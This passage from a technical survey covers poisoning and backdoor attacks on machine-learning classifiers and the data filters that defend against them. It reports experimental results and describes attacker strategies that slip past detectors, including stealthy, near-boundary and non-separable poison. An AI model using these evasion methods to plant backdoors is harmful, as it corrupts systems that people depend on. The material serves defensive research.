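The attacker's advantage depended partly on knowing how the defender trained the model. If the defender used a different loss function, or stopped after a single pass through the data, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the attacks remained effective against the other four filters. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large parameters and is supposed to limit the influence of individual samples, generally increased the damage under the centre-distance filter because it left the model less able to fit both the clean and the poisoned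 samples.

### Why some datasets are easier to poison

The permitted region has to be large enough for the clean data, which is a problem when there are many features. Suppose each feature varies independently within a class, with a standard deviation of 1. The typical distance from the class centre is about 1.4 with two features and 100 with 10,000, so with 10,000 features the filter has to accept points about 100 from the centre or it will discard nearly all the clean samples. If the two class centres are only 4 apart, an attacker can place a poisoned sample the full 100 away in a single direction, far past the opposite centre, and the filter will still accept it. The slab filter prevents this along the line between the centres, but not in other directions.

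The IMDB data have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most of these words reveal little about whether a review is positive. Steinhardt and colleagues concluded that irrelevant words enlarge the permitted region without moving the classes further apart.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on seven datasets in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They trained a linear classifier on clean data and used its scores to calculate the distance between the two classes' average scores, the spread of scores within each class, and the width of the range of scores a poisoned sample could have. The table shows the results for an SVM with 3% poison and no filter. Adult is a collection of census records, and the other digit pairs come from the same source as MNIST-1-7.

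| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width of permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
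| Enron without boundary emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The datasets with well-separated classes and a comparatively narrow permitted range were the hardest to poison. Accuracy on clean data poorly predicted how hard a dataset was to poison. The Adult classifier was wrong more than a fifth of the time before the attack, but poisoning raised its error only slightly.

For the last row, Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the clean classifier's decision boundary. This reduced the error on clean data from 2.9% to 0.2% but did not make the classifier harder to poison. The remaining data looked cleanly divided, but the region where the attacker could place new samples was no smaller.

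A filter does shrink that region. When Suya and colleagues applied the centre-distance and slab filters together to Enron, the ratio of separation to width rose from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attack still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filters.

These results are correlations, but theory gives some reason to think the relationship is causal. Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack exactly for two classes with bell-shaped distributions along a single feature. In typical cases, this attack did less damage when the classes were further apart relative to their spread and when the permitted range was narrower.

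The number of features can exaggerate the problem, because a thousand measurements of the same object may all depend on just two or three underlying quantities. That smaller number is roughly the data's intrinsic dimension. In *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) generated artificial data and varied the number of features separately from the complexity of the surface on which the data lay. Most defences became much less accurate as the complexity, a rough stand-in for intrinsic dimension, increased. Adding features had a much smaller effect.

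### Trusted data and robust averages

Trusted data can prevent an attacker from moving the filter. Knowing the true class centres reduced the worst error that Steinhardt and colleagues found on MNIST-1-7 from 40% to 4%. It did not protect the IMDB review dataset, where the attack worked without moving the filter. Paudice and colleagues tested their detector only on attacks that were not designed to evade it, so their results don't show how well it works against attacks that are.

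A defender also has to keep the trusted set clean, but people often miss poisoned samples whose labels are unchanged. A poisoned sample that gets in can help make similar ones look normal. Han and colleagues note that inspections and investigations of past attacks uncover both clean and poisoned samples, but that existing defences use only one kind. Their filter uses both. Known poisoned samples help identify others of the same kind, but Koh and colleagues warn that future attacks may look nothing like earlier ones.

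Defenders can also use the dates on which samples arrived. Koh and colleagues describe a 2008 method that assumes an attack will be confined to a few short periods of a long training history. The method requires no checked samples, but a patient attacker could evade it by spreading the poisoned samples out over time.

Robust statistics can estimate a centre without trusted data. In the four-point example, a single copy of (4, 0) moves the average first coordinate of the negative class from −2 to 0, but the median stays at −2. With thousands of features, taking the median of each one is not enough. If poison equal to 3% of the clean data all lies on one side, it moves the median of a bell-shaped feature by about 0.04 standard deviations. Over 10,000 features, those shifts add up to a distance of nearly 4, about as large as the gap between the classes in the earlier example. Newer algorithms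 prevent the error from growing with the number of features if the clean data meet certain conditions.

SEVER, a 2018 method, applies this approach to training. It calculates the gradient of each sample's loss, which is the direction in which that sample pushes the model, and discards samples whose gradients are outliers. Koh and colleagues called its early results promising but wanted to see it tested against attacks. (A related technique looks for outliers among a network's learned features and is mainly useful against backdoors.)

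*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tested SEVER on models that predict a number, such as a house price or an interest rate. It compared SEVER with TRIM, which repeatedly trains on the samples with the smallest errors, and with Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors. The attacker did not know which defence was in use, but tried to keep the poisoned samples within the normal range of errors around the clean model's predictions. One setting controlled how much damage the attacker would give up to make the samples less conspicuous.

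When the attack was at its most cautious setting, most of the defences led to worse predictions than using no defence. In one illustration, TRIM discarded several genuine points and kept all the poisoned ones. Such cautious attacks are stealthier but also do less damage to an unprotected model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the attacker could compensate by poisoning more samples, which may be easy if the data come from thousands of identical sensors with the same security flaw.

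BayesClean, a defence by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, accounts for the model's uncertainty about each prediction, so it treats an error of a given size as more suspicious where the model is confident than where clean data are scarce. Unlike many defences for regression, it does not require an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It did better than earlier methods when the poison was both stealthy and plentiful. However, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assumed the attacker had no knowledge of the defence, so its performance against an adaptive attacker remains uncertain.

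### Clustering by density

Groups of poisoned samples can pass a filter that measures distances to neighbours, but DBSCAN, a widely used clustering method, can detect them if they are separate from the clean data. A sample is a core point if more than a set number of samples lie within a distance r of it. Core points within r of each other join the same cluster, along with any other samples within r of a core point. The remaining samples are outliers. To filter training data, the defender runs DBSCAN on each class and keeps only the largest cluster, which removes isolated samples and small, tight groups.

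Ding and colleagues proved that discarding outliers before training can remove all the poison without losing any clean samples. Their proof assumes that every poisoned sample is more than a distance δ from the region the clean data occupy, and that there is enough clean data to fill that region densely. The number of clean samples needed grows at least in proportion to (Δ/δ)^ρ, where Δ is the width of the clean region and ρ is its intrinsic dimension. If Δ is ten times δ, each extra dimension multiplies the required data by at least ten. Ding and colleagues think a defender would need less data in practice, where a filter can be useful without removing every poisoned sample.

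The required gap is a strong assumption. It is plausible for flipped labels if the two classes are far apart, because a mislabelled sample then lies far from the other samples with its label. There may be no gap if the classes overlap or the attacker keeps the poisoned samples within the normal range.

In tests on artificial data, DBSCAN identified poison more accurately than the centre-distance and slab filters, and its accuracy fell less as the amount of poison increased. The loss and neighbour filters had F1 scores below 0.1. Koh and colleagues had designed one of the attacks to evade these other filters, not DBSCAN. The results do not show how DBSCAN would perform against an adaptive attacker, who could try to place poison close enough to the clean data to join the main cluster. Ding and colleagues also adjusted DBSCAN's settings until the number of samples outside the largest cluster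 matched the number of poisoned samples, which a real defender would not know.

Keeping only the largest cluster would also discard any genuine minority that forms its own cluster, such as a few hundred Welsh emails in a mostly English training set.

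## Finding backdoor samples that lie far from the boundary

Backdoor samples often lie further from the decision boundary than clean ones, because the model learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's label. Their loss may also fall unusually early in training. Filters that search near the boundary can miss them, but a defender can look for samples unusually far from it, or examine the features the model computes before the final classification.

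### Measuring the distance to the boundary

*MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) compared clean and triggered images by their certified radius, the distance an input can move in any direction without changing the model's answer. It estimated the radius by adding random noise to 200 clean and 200 triggered images from each of five datasets, using six types of trigger. On CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.015 for clean images and between 0.308 and 0.893 for triggered ones, depending on the trigger. Triggered images had the larger average in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset and trigger. The exception was a nearly invisible pattern on traffic signs.

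MDTD uses this difference to screen the inputs that a finished model receives. Calculating certified radii is slow, so it uses a quicker estimate of distance:

1. For an input x with label y, search for a small change δ that makes the model's answer wrong. MDTD does this with standard methods for making adversarial examples, which minimise −L(f(x + δ), y) + λ‖δ‖. L is the loss, so the first term favours changes that make the label look wrong, and the second penalises large changes.
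2. Do the same for a few hundred clean samples, and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the sizes of their changes.
3. Flag the input if the size of its change differs from μ by more than ασ.

The defender chooses α from the false positive rate they can accept, assuming that clean distances follow a bell curve. For a rate of 15%, α is 1.44. If the clean distances average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, MDTD flags any input with a distance above 0.172 or below 0.028. Using only the upper threshold would avoid flagging inputs very close to the boundary, many of which will be hard but genuine examples.

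The table gives true and false positive rates for one version of MDTD, which has full access to the model and uses 500 clean samples.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 71%, 17% | 89%, 9% | 4%, 13% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole image | 97%, 14% | 79%, 13% | 83%, 15% |
| Picture of a coffee mug | 100%, 14% | 100%, 18% | 99%, 13% |
| Multicoloured square | 100%, 13% | 98%, 19% | 100%, 14% |
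| Watermark | 100%, 17% | 100%, 16% | 100%, 14% |
| Nearly invisible pattern | 95%, 14% | 66%, 15% | 59%, 13% |

Among the flower images, MDTD flagged a smaller share of those with a white square than of the clean ones. Rajabi and colleagues point out that some of the flowers are white, which makes this trigger hard to distinguish from ordinary content. MDTD also worked on graphs, such as the structures of molecules, and on recordings of spoken commands, though it flagged over 20% of the clean recordings.

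### Applying the same measurement to training data

Rajabi and colleagues did not filter training data, but a defender could adapt their method to do so. The defender would train a model on the untrusted data, measure each training sample's distance to the boundary, discard the unusually distant ones, and retrain from scratch. The clean samples used to set the threshold should also be in the training set. A network usually fits its training samples better than new ones, so a threshold based on new samples could cause ordinary training samples to be wrongly discarded as too distant.

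False positives would be a serious problem. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images contain the faint cartoon, and the filter performs as well as MDTD did on CIFAR-10. It would catch about 486 of them but also discard about 6,700 clean images. Clean images far from the boundary are usually typical of their class, so losing some may do less harm than losing rare ones.

Rajabi and colleagues tested MDTD against two attacks by someone who knows about it. In the first, the attacker controls training and makes the model resistant to small changes, so that clean inputs also move away from the boundary. This weakened detection, but at the higher of two noise levels the CIFAR-10 models' accuracy fell from about 81% to 40% or less, which any user would notice. On the recordings, detection of one of the two triggers worsened with no loss of accuracy.

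The second attack requires control of only the data. The attacker gives some of the triggered samples their correct labels, which makes the trigger weaker evidence for the target label. Rajabi and colleagues' results for the white square suggest that this attack can be practical, although they judged it impractical because the backdoor works less often. With half of the triggered samples correctly labelled, the backdoor still worked 71% of the time and the model's accuracy was normal. MDTD's detection score fell from 0.77 to 0.16, which implies that it caught only about 9% of the triggered inputs if its false positive rate stayed near 15%. The other five triggers remained much easier to detect.

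### Spectral signatures

If an attacker adds a trigger to some pictures of aeroplanes and labels them "bird", the bird class will contain a large group of real birds and a small group of aeroplanes. The trained network puts both groups in the same class, but for different reasons, and its features often reveal the difference. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following filter:

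1. Train a network on the untrusted data and calculate a feature vector R(x) for every sample, usually from one of the last layers.
2. For each class, subtract the class average R̄ from every feature vector.
3. Find v, the top singular vector of the centred vectors. This is the direction along which they vary most.
4. Give each sample the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores from each class. The number removed is 1.5 times the most poisoned samples the defender thinks there could be.
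6. Retrain the network from scratch on the rest.

Suppose a class has four clean samples and one poisoned one, and each has only two features. The class average is (1, 0).

| Sample | Features | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Poisoned | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | 16 |

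The squares of the centred values add up to 22 for the first feature and 2 for the second, so v is (1, 0). Each score is therefore the square of the first centred value, and the poisoned sample has by far the highest score.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with small triggers, including single pixels. As few as 250 poisoned images, equal to 5% of the target class, made the backdoor work about 90% of the time. The filter often removed all the poisoned images. After retraining, the model's misclassification rate on triggered images was within 1% of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

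Adding triggered aeroplanes to the bird class barely changed the length of the class's average feature vector, from 78.75 to 78.86, but it raised the top singular value, which measures the variation along v, by 35%. Adding triggered cars to the cat class raised the top singular value by 85%. The method did not work on raw pixels, because ordinary differences between images hid the trigger. Comparing the lengths of the feature vectors or projecting them onto a random direction was also not enough.

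Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of the class, and let σ² be the largest variance of either group in any direction. If the squared distance between the groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, then some threshold on the projection onto v separates them, with less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. The required distance is about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24σ when 1% is. The filter can succeed at shorter distances, but rarer poison is harder to find because it contributes less to the variation that determines v.

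The filter also removes many clean samples. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker has chosen, so the filter removes the same number from each. With a limit of 250 poisoned samples, it discards 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of them are clean.

Some comparisons make the method look worse than this. In the MDTD experiments, it flagged about 75% of the poisoned images and almost as many of the clean ones. The filter's rule is to remove 1.5 times as many images as are poisoned, so roughly this would happen if half the images were poisoned. The test was probably unfair, because the filter assumes that poison is a small minority.

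The method performed badly in a fairer test in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which used poisoned images with no visible trigger and plausible labels. The defender knew which class to check. That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter could remove 135. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and about half of them for one pair, because their features were too similar to those of the clean images.

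Researchers still use spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models trained on source code. Every backdoor it tested worked 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for the two groups more directly. Their method also trains a network on the untrusted data and takes each sample's features, this time from the last hidden layer. It reduces each class's features to a few dimensions, then uses k-means to split the class into two clusters by assigning each sample to the nearer of two centres.

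K-means always produces two clusters, even if the class is clean, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests:

- Compare the sizes. In their experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, while poisoned classes split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. If the defender believes that an attacker could have poisoned at most 15% of a class, any cluster smaller than that is suspicious.
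- Calculate a silhouette score, which measures how clearly the clusters are separated. A score above about 0.10 to 0.15 suggests that the class really does contain two groups.
- Remove a cluster, retrain the network, and let it classify the removed samples. If more of them go to some other class than to the one on their labels, the cluster is probably poisoned.

Suppose a cluster contains 200 images labelled as speed limit signs. If the retrained network classifies 180 of them as stop signs and 10 as speed limit signs, the cluster almost certainly consists of mislabelled stop signs. The defender can correct the labels instead of discarding the images. A person can also check a cluster quickly by viewing its images side by side.

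Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. For the reviews, the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text. K-means almost always put more than 99% of the poisoned samples in a different cluster from the clean data.

These attacks all used false labels. The retraining test would probably fail against clean-label backdoors, because a clean network would predict the labels the poisoned images already have. The size test could flag a genuine minority, such as the few photographs that show a bird species in flight. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) states that clean and poisoned features do not separate well when the trigger is very subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. But Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors from that dataset, so the result may also depend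 on the network and the filter.

### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures score samples along the direction in which the class varies most, which may be unrelated to the poison. In the five-vector example, suppose the first two clean samples are at (0, 5) and (0, −5) instead. The average is still (1, 0), but the second feature now varies most, so v is (0, 1) and the poisoned sample has a score of zero.

| Sample | Features | Spectral score | Score after rescaling |
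|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 5) | 25 | 2 |
| Clean | (0, −5) | 25 | 2 |
| Clean | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Clean | (−1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Poisoned | (5, 0) | 0 | 50 |

SPECTRE, a method from 2021, corrects this by measuring each direction relative to how much the clean data vary along it. The score in the last column is the squared distance from the average of the four clean samples, after dividing each feature by its standard deviation among those samples. The poisoned sample now stands out, because a value of 5 is ordinary for the second feature but extreme for the first.

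The defender does not know which samples are clean, so SPECTRE uses robust statistics to estimate the clean average and covariance from the mixed data. The covariance describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. SPECTRE uses it to rescale the features so that clean data should vary equally in every direction. It then scores the samples by how far they lie along any directions in which the data still varies too much, and removes those with the highest scores.

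In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested SPECTRE. They gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned samples, which a real defender would not know. It caught an average of 86% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 but about 66% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes. Results varied greatly between attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of the images with a simple patch but 54% of those with a subtle distortion of the whole image.

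*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) also found SPECTRE unreliable. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one, and the attack hides a backdoor in that synthetic set. SPECTRE separated clean from poisoned samples well on images of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image dataset, even though it had to check only the target class.

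### When the poison does not separate

All three filters assume latent separability, meaning that clean and poisoned samples form distinct groups in feature space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* that many existing attacks produce this separation. They then designed attacks that made the two groups overlap while the backdoor still worked, and defences that relied on separation did poorly against these attacks.

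An attacker can also make separation less likely by choosing which images to poison. *Confidence-Driven Sampling for Backdoor Attacks* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared choosing images at random with choosing images to which a clean model gives almost the same probability for the target class as for their own class. These images start out near the boundary between the two classes. After a model was trained on the poisoned data, their features were closer to those of clean target-class images than the features of randomly chosen images were.

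The table shows how often each backdoor worked on CIFAR-10, with no filter and after filtering with spectral signatures. In each case, the attacker poisoned 0.2% of the training set, or about 100 images.

| Attack | Random, no filter | Near boundary, no filter | Random, filtered | Near boundary, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.9% | 93.6% | 0.5% | 20.2% |
| Blended image | 89.7% | 86.5% | 43.7% | 55.7% |
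| Qi and colleagues' blended attack | 76.5% | 73.6% | 62.0% | 70.1% |
| Qi and colleagues' patch attack | 97.5% | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.7% |

Choosing images near the boundary made every attack somewhat weaker without a filter but stronger with one. The gain was largest for BadNets, which the filter had almost completely stopped, and small for Qi and colleagues' patch attack, which was already evading the filter. Boundary images also helped when the attacker chose them with one type of network and the defender trained another, but the BadNets success rate after filtering was then only 11.8%.

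He and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simple model in which the features of the target class are spread evenly over a disc of radius r. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is relative to the spread of the data, is then 4d²/r² for a point at distance d from the centre. A poisoned sample at distance 3r scores 36, while one at 1.5r scores 9 and is much less conspicuous. The closer sample also affects how the model treats other triggered images less strongly, because it is less like a typical member of its original class.

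The revised version, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2024), also considers an attacker who controls only 1% of the training images and puts the trigger on a tenth of those. Against three defences, the backdoor worked 7% to 9% of the time when the attacker chose images near the boundary, and about 2% or less when the images were chosen at random. These rates are low, but an attacker who can submit many triggered inputs may need only one to succeed.

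Monitoring inputs near the decision boundary would not necessarily catch these samples. Before the attacker adds the trigger, they lie near the boundary of a clean model, but the defender's model has learned the trigger and may place them well inside the target class.

### Comparing samples with clean references

Yang and colleagues' own method, SCR, uses trusted samples to account for ordinary variation before it looks for poison. It needs about 30 clean samples per class, which means 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The defender does not need to know the trigger, the target class or the amount of poison. SCR works as follows:

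1. Train a network on the untrusted data and calculate features for the training samples and the clean references.
2. For each training sample, find the weighted average of references from the same class that comes closest to its features. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.
3. Subtract this average from the sample's features. The remainder, called the residual, is what the clean references cannot explain.
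4. In each class, look for a group of samples whose residuals are shifted in the same direction, and estimate the size of the shift.
5. Check only those classes whose shift is far larger than is typical for the dataset.
6. In those classes, measure how far each residual extends in the shared direction, and discard samples that exceed a threshold set by the clean references.

Suppose a class has three references with features (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A sample at (1, 1) is inside the triangle they form, so a weighted average of the references can match it exactly and the residual is zero. For a sample at (1, −3), the closest point in the triangle is (1, 0), so the residual is (0, −3). One such residual may only mean that the references do not cover an unusual image. If hundreds of samples have residuals close to (0, −3), a shared trigger is a more likely explanation.

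Yang and colleagues tested SCR against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and compared it with eight other detectors. Two of the strongest were confusion training, which adds deliberately mislabelled clean samples to make it hard for the network to fit anything except the backdoor, and SAM-Beatrix, which checks for unusual relationships between a network's activations. The table gives average true and false positive rates.

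| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7%, 2.0% | 99.9%, 0.4% | 99.8%, 0.2% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0%, 3.1% | 65.6%, 0.6% | 66.1%, 0.3% |
| Confusion training | 80.3%, 2.8% | 62.0%, 1.3% | 87.0%, 1.2% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2%, 5.0% | 68.8%, 5.1% | 77.8%, 5.0% |

SCR caught at least 98% of the poison in every test, including at least 98.6% against Qi and colleagues' blended attack. On every dataset, each of the other detectors missed more than 20% of the poison in at least one attack. In models retrained on data filtered with SCR, the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time on average. SCR removed nothing from the unpoisoned datasets.

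The false positive rates are low, but the target class loses a larger share of its clean data. A rate of 2% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to nearly 1,000 clean images. If they all come from the target class, which has about 5,000, it loses almost a fifth of its clean data. In the retraining tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class was 93.0% after SCR, compared with 95.3% when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned images. The difference was 3.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet, while overall accuracy barely changed.

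Checking only suspicious classes is essential, because SCR discarded 47% to 63% of the clean data without that step. The step assumes that the attacker has a single target class, which will stand out from the others. An attacker who targeted many classes could raise the typical shift until none of them looked unusual. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

The shared direction also matters. When Yang and colleagues scored samples by residual size alone, SCR caught only 16% of the poison on CIFAR-100. This suggests that an adaptive attacker should try to make the poisoned samples differ from one another. Yang and colleagues tested an attack designed against SCR, but the averages above do not include it.

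### Starting from a few verified examples

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, requires far fewer trusted samples, but some of them must be known to be poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the defender starts with two verified clean images from each of the ten classes and two verified poisoned images. These 22 images are too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares every other image with them.

It first trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to place images of the same class close together. The poison therefore has no influence on the features. SAGE then estimates the probability that an image x is poisoned:

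p(x) = Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)).

Both sums cover the verified images j. The similarity, sim, is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The label gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, and τ controls how much extra weight the most similar images get. SAGE discards x if p(x) is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13, and an image x has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. Then p(x) is 0.83, and SAGE discards the image. If its similarity to the clean examples is 0.8 instead, p(x) falls to 0.27 and SAGE keeps the image. Because the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones ten to one, SAGE removes an image only if it is clearly more similar to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones.

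Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on targeted attacks without triggers, including feature collision and gradient matching. On CIFAR-10, it found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting and removed between 769 and 995 images in total. No attack succeeded in more than 5% of trials. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only about half of the poisoned images, but removing them reduced one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

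Backdoors were harder to stop. The next table shows how often four clean-label backdoors still worked on CIFAR-10 after filtering. The attacker poisoned 10% of the target class, which is 1% of the whole training set. Narcissus uses an optimised trigger, while the three Wicked Oddities attacks use ordinary triggers but choose the most useful images to poison.

| Attack | No filter | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
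|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended image | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% |
| Wicked Oddities, wave pattern | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% |

Activation clustering did best against Narcissus but had almost no effect on the other three attacks. SAGE weakened all four and kept the model's accuracy at about 93% or higher. However, a backdoor that works a quarter to half of the time is still dangerous. These results do not show whether SAGE is better than SCR, because Yang and colleagues tested SCR on different attacks.

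SAGE removed several times as many clean images when the verified clean examples were chosen at random instead of balanced across the classes. The defender also has to obtain the two poisoned examples, which is difficult for clean-label poison.

Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attackers but do not test any. An attacker could try to make poisoned images less similar to the verified poison, though this is difficult without knowing the feature extractor or which images the defender has verified. A simpler approach is to vary the poisoned images so that finding two of them reveals little about the rest. Han and colleagues expect this to make each poisoned image less effective, but no one has yet measured by how much.

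## Filtering samples during training by loss and gradient

During training, a defender can see a sample's loss and its gradient, which the raw data does not show. The loss after each epoch, or pass through the data, shows how quickly the model learns the sample. The gradient of the loss shows in which direction the sample moves the model's parameters.

Both the loss and the gradient help identify the poisoned point in the four-point example with the squared loss. If all the parameters start at zero, a sample with label y first pushes the weights in the direction y · x. Each of the four genuine points pushes w₁ up by 2, while the poisoned point at (4, 0) with the label −1 pushes it down by 4. At the end of training, the poisoned point has a loss of 1.78, compared with 1 for each genuine positive and 0.11 for each genuine negative. Discarding the sample with the highest loss and retraining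 would restore the original boundary. With enough poison, though, the model fits the false labels, which is how attackers beat the loss filter on linear models.

The papers in this section give the amount of poison as a share of the whole training set.

### Trimming the samples with the highest loss

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, observed that neural networks often fit clean samples before corrupted ones. They therefore tried to find the parameters θ and the subset S that give the lowest total loss, where S contains a fraction α of the n training samples:

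min over θ and S of Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over i in S, with |S| = αn.

Trying every subset would take far too long, so their method alternates between two steps:

1. Calculate the loss of every sample under the current model and keep the αn samples with the lowest losses.
2. Train a new model on those samples.

A sample dropped in one round can return in a later one if the new model fits it. In the first few rounds, Shen and Sanghavi stopped training early, before the network could memorise wrong labels.

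The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of label error. Random errors assign any wrong class, while systematic errors give all the mislabelled images of a class the same wrong label.

| Correct labels | Type of error | No filter | Trimming | Trained on the correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Random | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| 70% | Random | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| 50% | Random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
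| 70% | Systematic | 73.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| 60% | Systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |

The defender has to choose α, and in these tests it was five percentage points below the true share of clean samples. On a small set of handwritten digits with only 30% correct labels, trimming raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.5%, but with α 15 points too low, accuracy fell to 68.0%. When 90% of the labels were correct, the same error lowered accuracy by only about two points.

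Shen and Sanghavi also studied linear regression in which the outputs may be wrong but the inputs are correct. They proved that if enough of the data is clean and α is below the clean share, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from an error caused by noise.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite pattern in backdoor attacks. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with each of nine attacks, the average loss always fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. In six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. Discarding the samples with the highest loss would therefore keep most of these poisoned images and remove hard clean ones.

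Discarding the images with the lowest losses does not work well either. Some poisoned images still have high losses, and some attacks succeed even if only 50 or 100 poisoned images remain. Clean images also reach low losses as training continues. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on data with a simple patch trigger, only 26% of the images in the lowest 1% of losses were poisoned.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) widens the gap before it looks for poison. Over 100 epochs, it works as follows:

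1. For the first 20 epochs, minimise sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ instead of the ordinary loss ℓ, with γ = 0.5. When a sample's loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean samples tend to stay near 0.5, while backdoor samples fall through because the model learns them so quickly.
2. Isolate the 1% of samples with the lowest losses.
3. Train on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy on clean data.
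4. For the last 20 epochs, minimise the loss on the other samples while maximising it on the isolated ones. This breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

With this change to the loss, every isolated image in the patch test was poisoned, but ABL had isolated only 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. Discarding those 500 and retraining left the backdoor working 100% of the time, whereas step 4 reduced its success to 3%. ABL is therefore more a training method than a filter, because it needs the poisoned images it finds as counterexamples.

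Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average success rate from 98% to 8%. Accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 89.1% for a model trained normally on clean data. ABL still reduced the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27% when half of the training set was poisoned.

Later tests were less favourable. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tested ABL with the best value of γ for each attack. A blended-image backdoor still worked more than 99.9% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, and one that subtly distorts the whole image worked 56% of the time on CIFAR-10.

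### Why the loss signal reverses

Shen and Sanghavi had also tested trimming against a backdoor attack. They added a watermark to 250 CIFAR-10 images, labelled them as the target class, and discarded the 2% of the training set with the highest losses. In four tests, the attack's success rate fell from at least 96% to at most 1.3%, with almost no change in accuracy. Their backdoor samples must therefore have had high losses early in training, whereas those in the ABL experiments had low ones.

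The amount of poison probably explains much of the difference. The 250 images made up about 0.5% of the training set, compared with 10% in the ABL experiments. Li and colleagues found that the loss on backdoor samples falls faster when there are more of them.

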